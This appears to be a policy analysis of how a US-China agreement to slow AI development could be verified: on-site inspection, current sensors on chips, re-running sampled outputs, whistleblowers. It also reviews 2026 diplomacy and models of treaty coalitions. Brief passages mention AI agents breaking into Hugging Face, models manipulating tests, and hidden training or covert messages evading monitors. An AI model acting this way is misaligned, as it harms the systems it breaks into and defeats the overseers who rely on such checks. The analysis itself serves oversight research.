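Inspectors inside a declared data centre can learn much more. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes visits in which inspectors would match the chips' identifiers to a register, read activity logs, examine records of large training runs and confirm that the operator uses only approved types of chip. In a stricter version, inspectors would be present at all times to catch anyone tampering with the hardware. None of this requires new technology, so visits could begin as soon as both governments agreed to them. But inspectors can't tell what the chips are calculating just by looking at them.

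AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) describes whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier companies. They would have read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, and could question employees and handle the hardware. To prevent recursive self-improvement, they would examine the jobs that used the most compute and limit how long AI agents could work on their own. According to the article, much of the monitoring equipment already exists because most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes. AI agents could search the logs for suspicious activity before a person looked at them.

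This method could cover rules that chip counting cannot, such as a ban on letting AI do research by itself. It would also show a rival nearly everything, but the article argues that AI companies' secrets leak anyway, because employees change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on the company Slack, and no company can keep a determined state out of its networks.

Spies already obtain secrets, but piecemeal and late, whereas inspectors would see them all as they appeared. If the agreement later collapsed, the country that had been behind would know the leader's methods, and the leader would have lost much of the advantage it was counting on as a fallback. Anthropic redacted key evidence from the report of METR, an American organisation it had invited in, and Chinese inspectors would presumably meet more resistance.

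### Devices on and around the chips

Verification hardware, some of it built into the chips, could monitor them without showing a foreign inspector the code. With secure boot, a chip starts only with approved system software, which could then log what the chip does and sign the log. Confidential Computing, a related feature, lets one party run an agreed test on another's model without seeing the model. A chip could also be designed to stop working unless it regularly received a new licence.

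Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand an attack by a state. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

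Another risk of licences is that whoever issues them could shut down a rival's data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. American and Chinese officials would also have to trust chips that the other side might have designed or altered.

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because engineers can add them to existing chips. One type, a network tap, logs a sample of the data that passes between chips. The strongest taps would need new versions of the hardware that sits next to the chips and often comes packaged with them. Sensors that measure electric current are simpler, and the newest experiments focus on them.

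In November, Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026). Kimpson built a detector using only recordings of permitted work, here idling and running an existing model, and it flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows in which the chip was training a model, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

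Two earlier tests in 2026 instead used detectors that learned from examples of forbidden training. The detectors were 97% and 98% accurate on ordinary cases, but one caught only 43% of training disguised in a way its examples had not covered. Teaching a detector what is permitted seems better, since inspectors don't have to guess how the other side will cheat.

Kimpson's experiment is still far from what a treaty would need. The chip was training a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and nobody was adjusting the disguise in response to the detector. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Inspectors can test the monitor with training they arrange themselves, but this exposes only some of the failures.

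False alarms would also be a problem at scale. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is very good for one chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could react only when many chips raised alarms together, as would happen during a large training run, but then small runs would be easier to hide.

A rival can learn little about the model itself from a current sensor. The host mainly worries that someone has hidden a spying device in it. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use sensors of the same simple design, which each would be free to take apart.

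### Re-running samples of the work

Inspectors can also check an operator's declaration by repeating some of the work. *If you can't trust then verify* explains a draft scheme by Naci Cankaya that does not need chips both sides trust. An optical splitter, a piece of glass with no electronics, sends the inspectors' computer a copy of everything that leaves the data centre. That computer stores a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data.

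Later, the inspectors pick some outputs at random. The operator must bring the original request and the model into a sealed room inside the data centre, where both sides' computers repeat the calculation and compare fingerprints. Because the inspectors already hold the original fingerprint, the operator can't invent a harmless explanation after learning which outputs they picked. Only a signed verdict leaves the room, so the inspectors' home country never receives the model and learns little beyond whether each sampled output was genuine and permitted.

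Suppose that 2% of a data centre's workloads are illicit and inspectors check 150 at random. The chance that all 150 are permitted is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or a little under 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one illicit workload. That chance is almost the same whether the data centre runs a hundred thousand workloads or a hundred million.

Smaller violations need more checks, but they also achieve less. The table assumes a data centre with 100,000 chips in the H100 class.

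| Illicit share | Random checks for a 95% chance of detection | Chips involved | Time they need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 2,000 | 2 weeks |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 200 | 5 months |
| 0.02% | 15,000 | 20 | 4 years |

Cankaya's scheme envisages thousands of checks a day, which would be more than enough to catch the violations in the first two rows and would catch the one in the third within days. If the checks work, a state would find it very hard to exceed the MIRI ceiling undetected in a data centre it had declared.

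Inspectors should sample hours of chip use rather than jobs. If one forbidden training run takes up 2% of the computing time but is only one job out of 10,000, a random sample of 150 jobs has a 1.5% chance of including it, while a random sample of 150 hours of chip use has a 95% chance. Inspectors also have to recognise the violation when they check one of those hours. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of catching it falls to 78%.

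Honestly reported work can also fail a check, because AI chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice. If 1% of honestly reported workloads failed for this reason, 150 checks would produce one or two false accusations alongside about three correct ones. Baker and colleagues recommend responding in steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, and only later demanding that a data centre temporarily stop work.

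The scheme is at an early stage. It suits a data centre that runs finished models, where each request is a separate piece of work. Training is harder to re-run because all the chips depend on each other's results. Under typical conditions, inspectors would have to take over the whole data centre and start from the last saved version of the model. Newer methods that divide training among loosely connected groups of chips might let inspectors re-run only one group's share.

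An agreement could instead allow certain data centres only to run existing models, and inspectors would check that they never train new ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets a high standard for this. To be confident that it would slow training substantially, its author wants at least one of three things:

- proof of what the chips are doing that covers more than 95% of their computation
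- a wipe of the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy the progress of a hidden training run
- re-running of outputs so exact that less than 0.01% of the capacity for outgoing data could carry hidden messages

The author knew of no prototype that had met any of these standards. Kimpson's sensor might eventually help with the first standard, but it shows only that a chip's work looks like the permitted kind.

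### What the sample leaves out

The 95% in the sampling example applies only to workloads on the inspectors' list. If the illicit 2% runs in an undeclared building, the inspectors could check every workload on the list and still not find it.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked on a bomb in places the inspectors didn't visit, some of them on the same site as the declared material. The agency later sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need such powers from the start, including the power to carry out challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious sites at short notice.

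Research that needs little compute is even harder to check. A team looking for a more efficient training method can test its ideas on small models, and distillation also needs little compute. The MIRI draft begins to require approval at 10²² FLOP. Twenty chips can complete a run of that size in about two weeks, and they would fit in three servers in an office. Baker and colleagues expect the problem to grow as chips and algorithms improve. They think verification can't hold back a given capability indefinitely, but it can give governments time to prepare defences.

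### Staff, whistleblowers and spies

The best way to find research that leaves no trace in a data centre is to hear about it from the people doing it. Scher and colleagues would enforce their ban on dangerous algorithm research partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check on AI developers, along with audits, software records and hardware.

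Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new equipment, so governments could introduce them quickly. Staff would see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and perhaps earn a reward for reporting a violation. An agreed list of questions would limit what interviews revealed about a company's research. But a state can weaken both methods by choosing loyal staff, watching them and punishing their families.

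Large projects are harder to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. As of 2026, AI already does much of the work that used to require those people, so a secret project could involve fewer people who might report it. Baker and colleagues foresaw this problem and suggested training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, though someone could remove that training.

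National intelligence services can check on a rival without its permission. They already recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computers, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from them. Their work reveals nothing to the other side unless they use what they find. However, an agency that accuses a rival may have to expose its source to convince anyone else, and governments without strong intelligence services would have to take the accusation on trust.

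### Missiles and germs

Missile inspections worked well for the United States and the Soviet Union. Their 1987 treaty banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, and by 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so American inspectors lived beside the factory and X-rayed any container large enough to hold the banned missile. They stayed for two decades under this treaty and a later one, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

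Inspection worked there because the inspectors only had to watch for one type of large object leaving through a known gate. Each side could also see the evidence for itself, which reduced the need for trust. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, the United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove much until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

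This case counts against relying on whistleblowers. If each of the 30,000 staff had had an independent 1% chance of speaking out, exposure would have been practically certain, yet the secret largely held for more than 15 years. The scientists knew only their own part, faced severe punishment for speaking out and often believed that the Americans were doing the same. The case does not show that inspections fail, because nobody carried any out.

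A large training run, like missile production, needs a big building full of equipment from a few suppliers. But a small team can research better algorithms in an ordinary building, as it can with biology. Inspectors might therefore be able to enforce an agreement's limits on large training runs well, but hardly enforce its limits on algorithm research at all.

### Whether this is good enough to start

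Those who want to start now don't claim that the devices are ready. AI Frontiers proposes human inspectors because a state could defeat today's privacy-preserving hardware, which could take years to perfect. A joint slowdown supervised by these inspectors would give the two countries time to develop better tools. Scher and colleagues believe their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but might not be after further advances in AI.

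Amodei is more cautious about what the United States and China could enforce on each other. His plan relies on export controls and an American lead, which would offer some protection if China cheated.

Baker and colleagues take a position between these. They expect methods based on people to provide some assurance with little preparation. They also outline plausible answers to every technical difficulty they identified, but they expect that states could defeat the hardware methods until engineers have built and tested much better versions. Kimpson's experiment is the kind of progress they asked for, but it covers one chip rather than the thousands they were writing about.

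Wagman, whose pact would work without trust, thinks the two governments should give up on negotiating a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. Instead, they would agree in advance to slow or stop certain kinds of development when warning signs appeared, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual rise in the use of chips. Her idea avoids the hard question of how fast AI should advance, but only the rise in chip use is likely to be visible from outside. The governments would still need people inside the companies to detect the other signs.

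Her argument that cheating only has to be detectable and leave the cheater worse off is sound within limits. In the low-risk version of the constructed example, a penalty of 5 makes cheating unprofitable if inspectors have a 95% chance of catching it, but the penalty must exceed 22.5 if the chance is only 20%. So weak verification can still support an agreement between states that are able and willing to impose harsh penalties, unless the breakout time is too short for anyone to respond.

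How thorough verification must be depends on what the agreement forbids. The two countries could probably use chip records, inspectors and satellites to verify a ban on the largest training runs now, because such a run occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months and many people would know about it. The same methods would give each country little confidence that the other was obeying a ban on algorithm research. A limit on automated research falls in between, and it may be enforceable only if both countries accept something close to whole-lab inspection.

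Chinese and Western researchers have begun to discuss these choices together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares methods based on human oversight, technical proof and computing infrastructure. The researchers say the methods vary in maturity and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop the tools in a way that both trust.

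In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment. American scientists measured an explosion at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured one in Nevada. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests but had never ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. Both ratified it in 1990. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the experiment, which helped arms-control agreements to progress. For AI, each country could let the other's engineers attach sensors to a few hundred chips in one data centre and try to find training runs that the hosts had deliberately hidden. Neither country would have to limit its AI development first, and both would learn how many hidden runs the methods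 fail to detect.

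## What governments have agreed so far

No governments have agreed with each other to slow or stop AI development, so inspectors have no limits to check yet. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about accidents. France, Canada and four other countries signed a declaration on AI safety, and the UN Secretary-General called for a worldwide framework.

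| Date in 2026 | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Trump and Xi meet | Agreement to hold talks on AI |
| 23–25 September, Washington | Xi's state visit | Agreement to continue the talks and set up an incident channel |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Voluntary pledge by six countries and ten companies |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi meet | Statements on human control of AI, which the two sides describe differently |
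| 23 November | UN Secretary-General's call | Request, with no commitment from any state |

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which appeared before the autumn summits, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

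Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). Expectations were low. The consultant Paul Triolo thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes them as part of wider trade consultations.

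At the end of Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to both accounts, the governments had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and would set up "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the White House text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The White House also writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese government writes "AI".

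Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or lets the other side ask questions about it. Bessent has said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. By contrast, the 1963 US-Soviet hotline agreement included an annex that specified the cable route and the teleprinters.

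If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, a quick warning might have kept Beijing from mistaking the accident for an American cyberattack. But OpenAI would first have had to tell the US government, and an official would then have had to judge the incident serious enough to report to a rival. China would also have had to answer. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel would help even less with verification, because a state that was breaking a limit would be unlikely to report itself.

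Putting AI under the officials who negotiate tariffs gives it senior attention but also exposes the talks to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says China saw the 2024 talks partly as a way to stabilise the wider relationship, much like its earlier climate talks with the United States. That precedent is worrying if the AI channel is to work in a crisis, because China suspended the climate talks in August 2022 over the House Speaker's visit to Taiwan.

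It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither the Chinese account of their meeting nor Bessent's remarks after it, as Reuters reported them, mention a separate session of the dialogue. If the leaders' conversation was the November round, they had little time to discuss testing methods, because they had only an hour to cover all their topics, including soybeans and Iran.

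### Shenzhen

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This sounds like the most substantial AI agreement of the year.

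The Chinese account is vaguer and does not mention military decisions. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". So the two leaders may have agreed on a principle, but only one side has described it as an agreement. Even if both governments confirmed it, the rule would restrict how armies use AI but not how AI is developed.

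Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). But on the same day he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

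### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The two leading powers, the United States and China, did not sign, nor did Google or Meta. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk.

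A company can keep such a promise while developing AI as fast as it likes. The alerts could still be useful, since they might reach governments outside the US-China channel. Two leading American developers have also made foreign governments a promise that the US government did not, although nobody can enforce it.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can propose a framework but cannot bind any state to it. General Assembly resolutions are mostly not binding. The Security Council can pass binding ones, but the United States and China can each veto them. An American official told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control and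 global governance of AI, and Trump said much the same in Shenzhen. Guterres's deadline is therefore likely to pass without a framework that includes the United States, unless Trump changes his mind.

### Why the administration says America cannot pause

Bessent has explained the American position in most detail. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the race (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). After Shenzhen he said the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

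His claim that America can't pause because China won't depends on two judgements: that China would carry on if America paused, and that falling behind China would be worse than the dangers of continuing. The administration has not tested whether China would carry on. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, and neither government has reported asking the other for one.

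Taken literally, Bessent's reason would disappear if China agreed to pause, but Trump's reasons would remain. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. In the terms of the constructed example, Bessent talks like a stag hunt player who doubts his partner, while Trump talks like a prisoner's dilemma player who would rather win. A Chinese promise that American inspectors could check could persuade only the stag hunt player.

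The administration does accept rules that don't weaken its position in the race. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". By that standard, exchanges on testing and warnings about accidents are acceptable, but a limit on training is not.

### What Chinese officials, media and academics say

Chinese officials speak more warmly about international rules than their American counterparts. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in May that the two countries, as leading AI powers, needed to work together. At the 2023 summit in Britain, China signed the declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. That proposal is mainly about shared rules and wider access to the technology, and it would not slow anyone's AI development.

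Guo made his best-known comment, about "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", on 14 September, in answer to a question about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. People often take the comment as a rejection of a slowdown, but a spokesperson could object to that argument and still want a joint limit.

State media have attacked the slowdown itself. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), based partly on interviews with Chinese analysts, concluded that the American companies wanted to keep their dominance of the market. It cited Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, including $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon, as evidence that the company did not intend to slow down. Liu Dian of Fudan University told the paper that established companies could absorb the cost of testing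 and audits while smaller ones would struggle. Liang Huaixin of the University of International Business and Economics saw the slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American advantage in AI.

Part of this charge is plainly true, since Amodei says he wants to keep export controls and an American lead. But the danger could be real whatever his motives, and Anthropic has since delayed its pretraining by six weeks, which slightly weakens the point about its spending. The charge also fits the American government poorly, because it opposes the slowdown. Global Times itself quotes David Sacks accusing the companies of trying to capture their regulators, and he and the Chinese analysts distrust Anthropic for some of the same reasons.

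Academic criticism is more practical. The June analysis from Fudan University argues that AI could pass through several generations while governments negotiated a pause, and that no agreement could cover the thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups in the field. It also cites the Pentagon's agreements in May with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified military networks, where outsiders would find it harder to check what the companies were doing. The argument about start-ups is the weakest, because very few of them can afford a frontier training run. The argument about classified work is strong and also applies to China's military.

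Other Chinese academics want to go further than their government has. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University's security centre, writes that practical cooperation should accompany competition. She finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

Chinese developers have said less in public about slowing down, and the clearest evidence of their views predates the events of 2026. Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments that December. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng,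 said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence.

They also have a commercial reason to keep developing AI. Global Times cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on the platform, more than American models, and that developers have built over 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series. A pause that also banned the release of open weights would take away the main way Chinese companies compete abroad.

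### Would China refuse?

Those who expect China to refuse a pause can point to Gao Wen's remark that development is paramount, and to China's position on nuclear arms talks. Trump has wanted talks with China and Russia on reducing nuclear weapons since his first term. China has consistently refused, on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. China is also behind in AI, and a state that is behind loses more from a freeze than the state in the lead.

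There is also evidence that China would join an agreement under certain conditions. Its leaders have repeatedly called for human control and for coordination with the United States, and Chinese critics of a slowdown mostly object to who proposed it, who would benefit and how anyone would verify it. A treaty could address all of these objections. But calling for human control requires no concessions, so a government that wanted to look responsible without making any would say the same things.

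The third possibility, which best fits the public record, is that nobody has seriously asked China. The proposals so far have come from American executives, researchers and campaigners, and the one Beijing turned down was a company's essay. None of these people can promise that the United States would stop, and the president, who could, says he won't.

This does not show that China would accept a real offer, and China would probably refuse Amodei's version. A limit that applied equally to both countries would have a better chance, though judging by the nuclear precedent, even this might look unfair to the country that is behind. American officials could find out more by privately raising one such limit in the dialogue, such as a waiting period like Amodei's. If China flatly refused, that would at least provide evidence for Bessent's argument, which it now lacks.

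### Other countries that matter

If the United States and China did agree to limit AI development, they would need some countries to help enforce the limit and others not to host developers trying to avoid it.

| Country or territory | What it has |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML, the only maker of the machines that pattern the most advanced chips |
| Taiwan | TSMC, which manufactures most of those chips |
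| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the fast memory that AI chips need |
| Japan | Tokyo Electron and the main suppliers of chipmaking chemicals |
| Germany | Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines |
| Britain | Google DeepMind's headquarters and a well-staffed AI Security Institute |
| France | Mistral, a developer of general-purpose models |
| Canada | Leading research centres in Montreal and Toronto, and the developer Cohere |
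| United Arab Emirates | A data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts |
| Malaysia | Large data centres, some of which rent chips to Chinese companies |
| India | A very large pool of software engineers |

The first five could stop the supply of new chips but do not lead in building models. Britain, France and Canada have researchers who could build frontier systems if they had enough computing power. The Emirates have the computing power but not enough of these researchers. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 5 gigawatts would power about 3.6 million H100-class chips, 36 times as many as a developer needs for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month. Many of those chips would be American, so the US government has some say over who uses them. But the Emirates would still be among the best places to go for a company that wanted to leave a country with strict limits.

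### Where this leaves a staged plan

The dialogue and the incident channel belong at the start of confidence-building, the first stage of MIRI's staged proposal. The two governments have promised to warn each other about accidents, but neither has promised to declare its chips, admit inspectors or give notice of a large training run.

None of the four agreements with China in Amodei's third step exists either. The planned exchange on testing comes closest to his second, but it would compare methods rather than set a shared standard that models must meet before release. The Paris Call and the White House Accord are still company promises backed by governments, and no national law yet makes them binding. None of these measures pauses or slows AI development.

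Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could finish the work they began in September by naming the officials who will staff the channel and agreeing on which incidents each side must report.

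## Persuading states that stay out

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, more than 190 other countries would still have to decide whether to accept the limit. If China refused, a coalition without it would have to find something that might persuade it to join. States stay out for different reasons, so an offer that persuades one may not persuade another.

A leading rival may refuse to join because it has its own chips, researchers and models and expects to do better in a race than under the agreement. China would be in this position if the democracies agreed on a limit without it. To join, such a state needs terms that leave it no weaker than its rivals.

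A smaller state may host developers fleeing the rules. It probably wants investment and jobs rather than superintelligence, so a coalition could offer it legitimate business instead, or make the move useless to the developers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the MIRI draft, proposes that members forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach, equip or otherwise help banned research anywhere in the world. It also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, so a host would have to offer them more. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who moved could make a difference.

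Most countries would be outside the agreement. They have no frontier AI developers and may not object to it, but members have to help pay for monitoring everyone else. The cost per member is highest at the start, when few members share it and many outsiders need monitoring, and it is hardest on small economies. The MIRI team therefore proposes that the founding powers do most of the early monitoring and help poorer members with their costs.

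Better terms of membership won't help with a member that cheats in secret, because it has already joined. In 2018, for example, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a chemical banned under the Montreal Protocol on ozone, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities acted against illegal production. Scientists detected these emissions by sampling the air, which would not reveal a hidden training run, so an AI agreement would have to rely on inspections and penalties.

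### Why voluntary treaties stay small

No outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, which means that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The economist Scott Barrett studied such treaties with two models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and found that they can do little when many countries share the problem.

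Suppose, for example, that ten states each choose whether to hold back on AI development. A state that holds back loses 3.5 and gives a benefit of 1 to every state, itself included. No state would do this alone, since it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If k states form a coalition and hold back, each member gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k.

In a coalition of four, each member gets 0.5. If one left, the other three would get −0.5 each by continuing to hold back, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0. All four therefore stay. In a coalition of five, each member gets 1.5, but a state that left would get 4, because the other four would still do better by holding back. A member would also gain by leaving a coalition of any size from six to ten, so only the coalition of four is stable.

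This assumes that no other state follows the first one that leaves. If each state expects others to follow, a coalition of eight is also stable. A member gets 4.5 by staying but would get 4 by leaving, because its exit would set off others until only four members remained.

Changing the cost of restraint produces an odd result.

| Cost of holding back | Stable coalition | Total gain with that coalition | Total gain if all ten hold back |
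|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 states | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 states | 26 | 65 |
| 8.5 | 9 states | 13.5 | 15 |

The coalition is largest when states have the least to gain from cooperating. When restraint is valuable and requires little sacrifice, a couple of states will practice it anyway, and the others can benefit without joining.

Real treaties are often larger than this. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, notes that the average environmental agreement has 25 countries. But some large treaties require little of their members, and that may be the only reason so many states joined. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, for example, 35 countries promised to cut their emissions by an average of just 5% from 1990 levels.

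Members can change the result by penalising outsiders. When all ten states are members, each gets 6.5, and a state that left would get 9. A penalty of 2.5 removes the gain from leaving, and a slightly larger one makes every state prefer to stay. The larger penalty would also draw a fifth state into the coalition of four, then a sixth, and so on until all ten had joined. The example leaves out the cost to members of imposing the penalty, which can be high for trade sanctions. Barrett (2000) accepts that diplomats cannot secure an ideal treaty when participation is voluntary, but thinks they could often do better than they have, and that they fall short partly because they misunderstand the problem.

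### When one outsider can undo the rest

In the example, each state's restraint is worth the same, so nine states out of ten provide nine-tenths of the benefit. With AI, one reckless project could cause a catastrophe for everyone, and the MIRI team warns that it could nullify the sacrifices of all the members. A partial agreement can even raise the risk per project, because the cautious states slow down and leave the most advanced development to the others.

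Suppose three capable states are outside an agreement, and each has an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 87.5%. It falls to 75% when one state joins, 50% when a second joins, and zero when the last joins. Because the last state removes 50 percentage points of risk, compared with 12.5 for the first, it can ask for the most in return, as Russia did before it ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

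Which states join matters more than how many. An agreement among only the few states that have frontier developers or make AI chips might remove most of the danger, while one with 190 members but without China would leave a large part of it untouched. It would still matter whether the other states joined, mainly because membership would stop them from hosting AI development that had been paused elsewhere.

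The same feature can make an agreement easier to keep, because each capable state knows that its own restraint is essential. As in the stag hunt, none would then want to leave, even without a penalty, as long as all their governments believed in the danger.

### Trade penalties in practice

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a "climate club", whose members would adopt a common target price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside it. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), he found that without penalties on outsiders, the only stable coalitions hardly cut emissions, but that small trade penalties could hold together a large coalition that cut them deeply.

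No group of countries has tried this in full. A small club would have trouble starting, because it would buy too little from outsiders to put much pressure on them, and they could retaliate with tariffs. The closest policy is the European Union's carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement, which took full effect in 2026. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market. The European charge was one reason, though probably not the only one.

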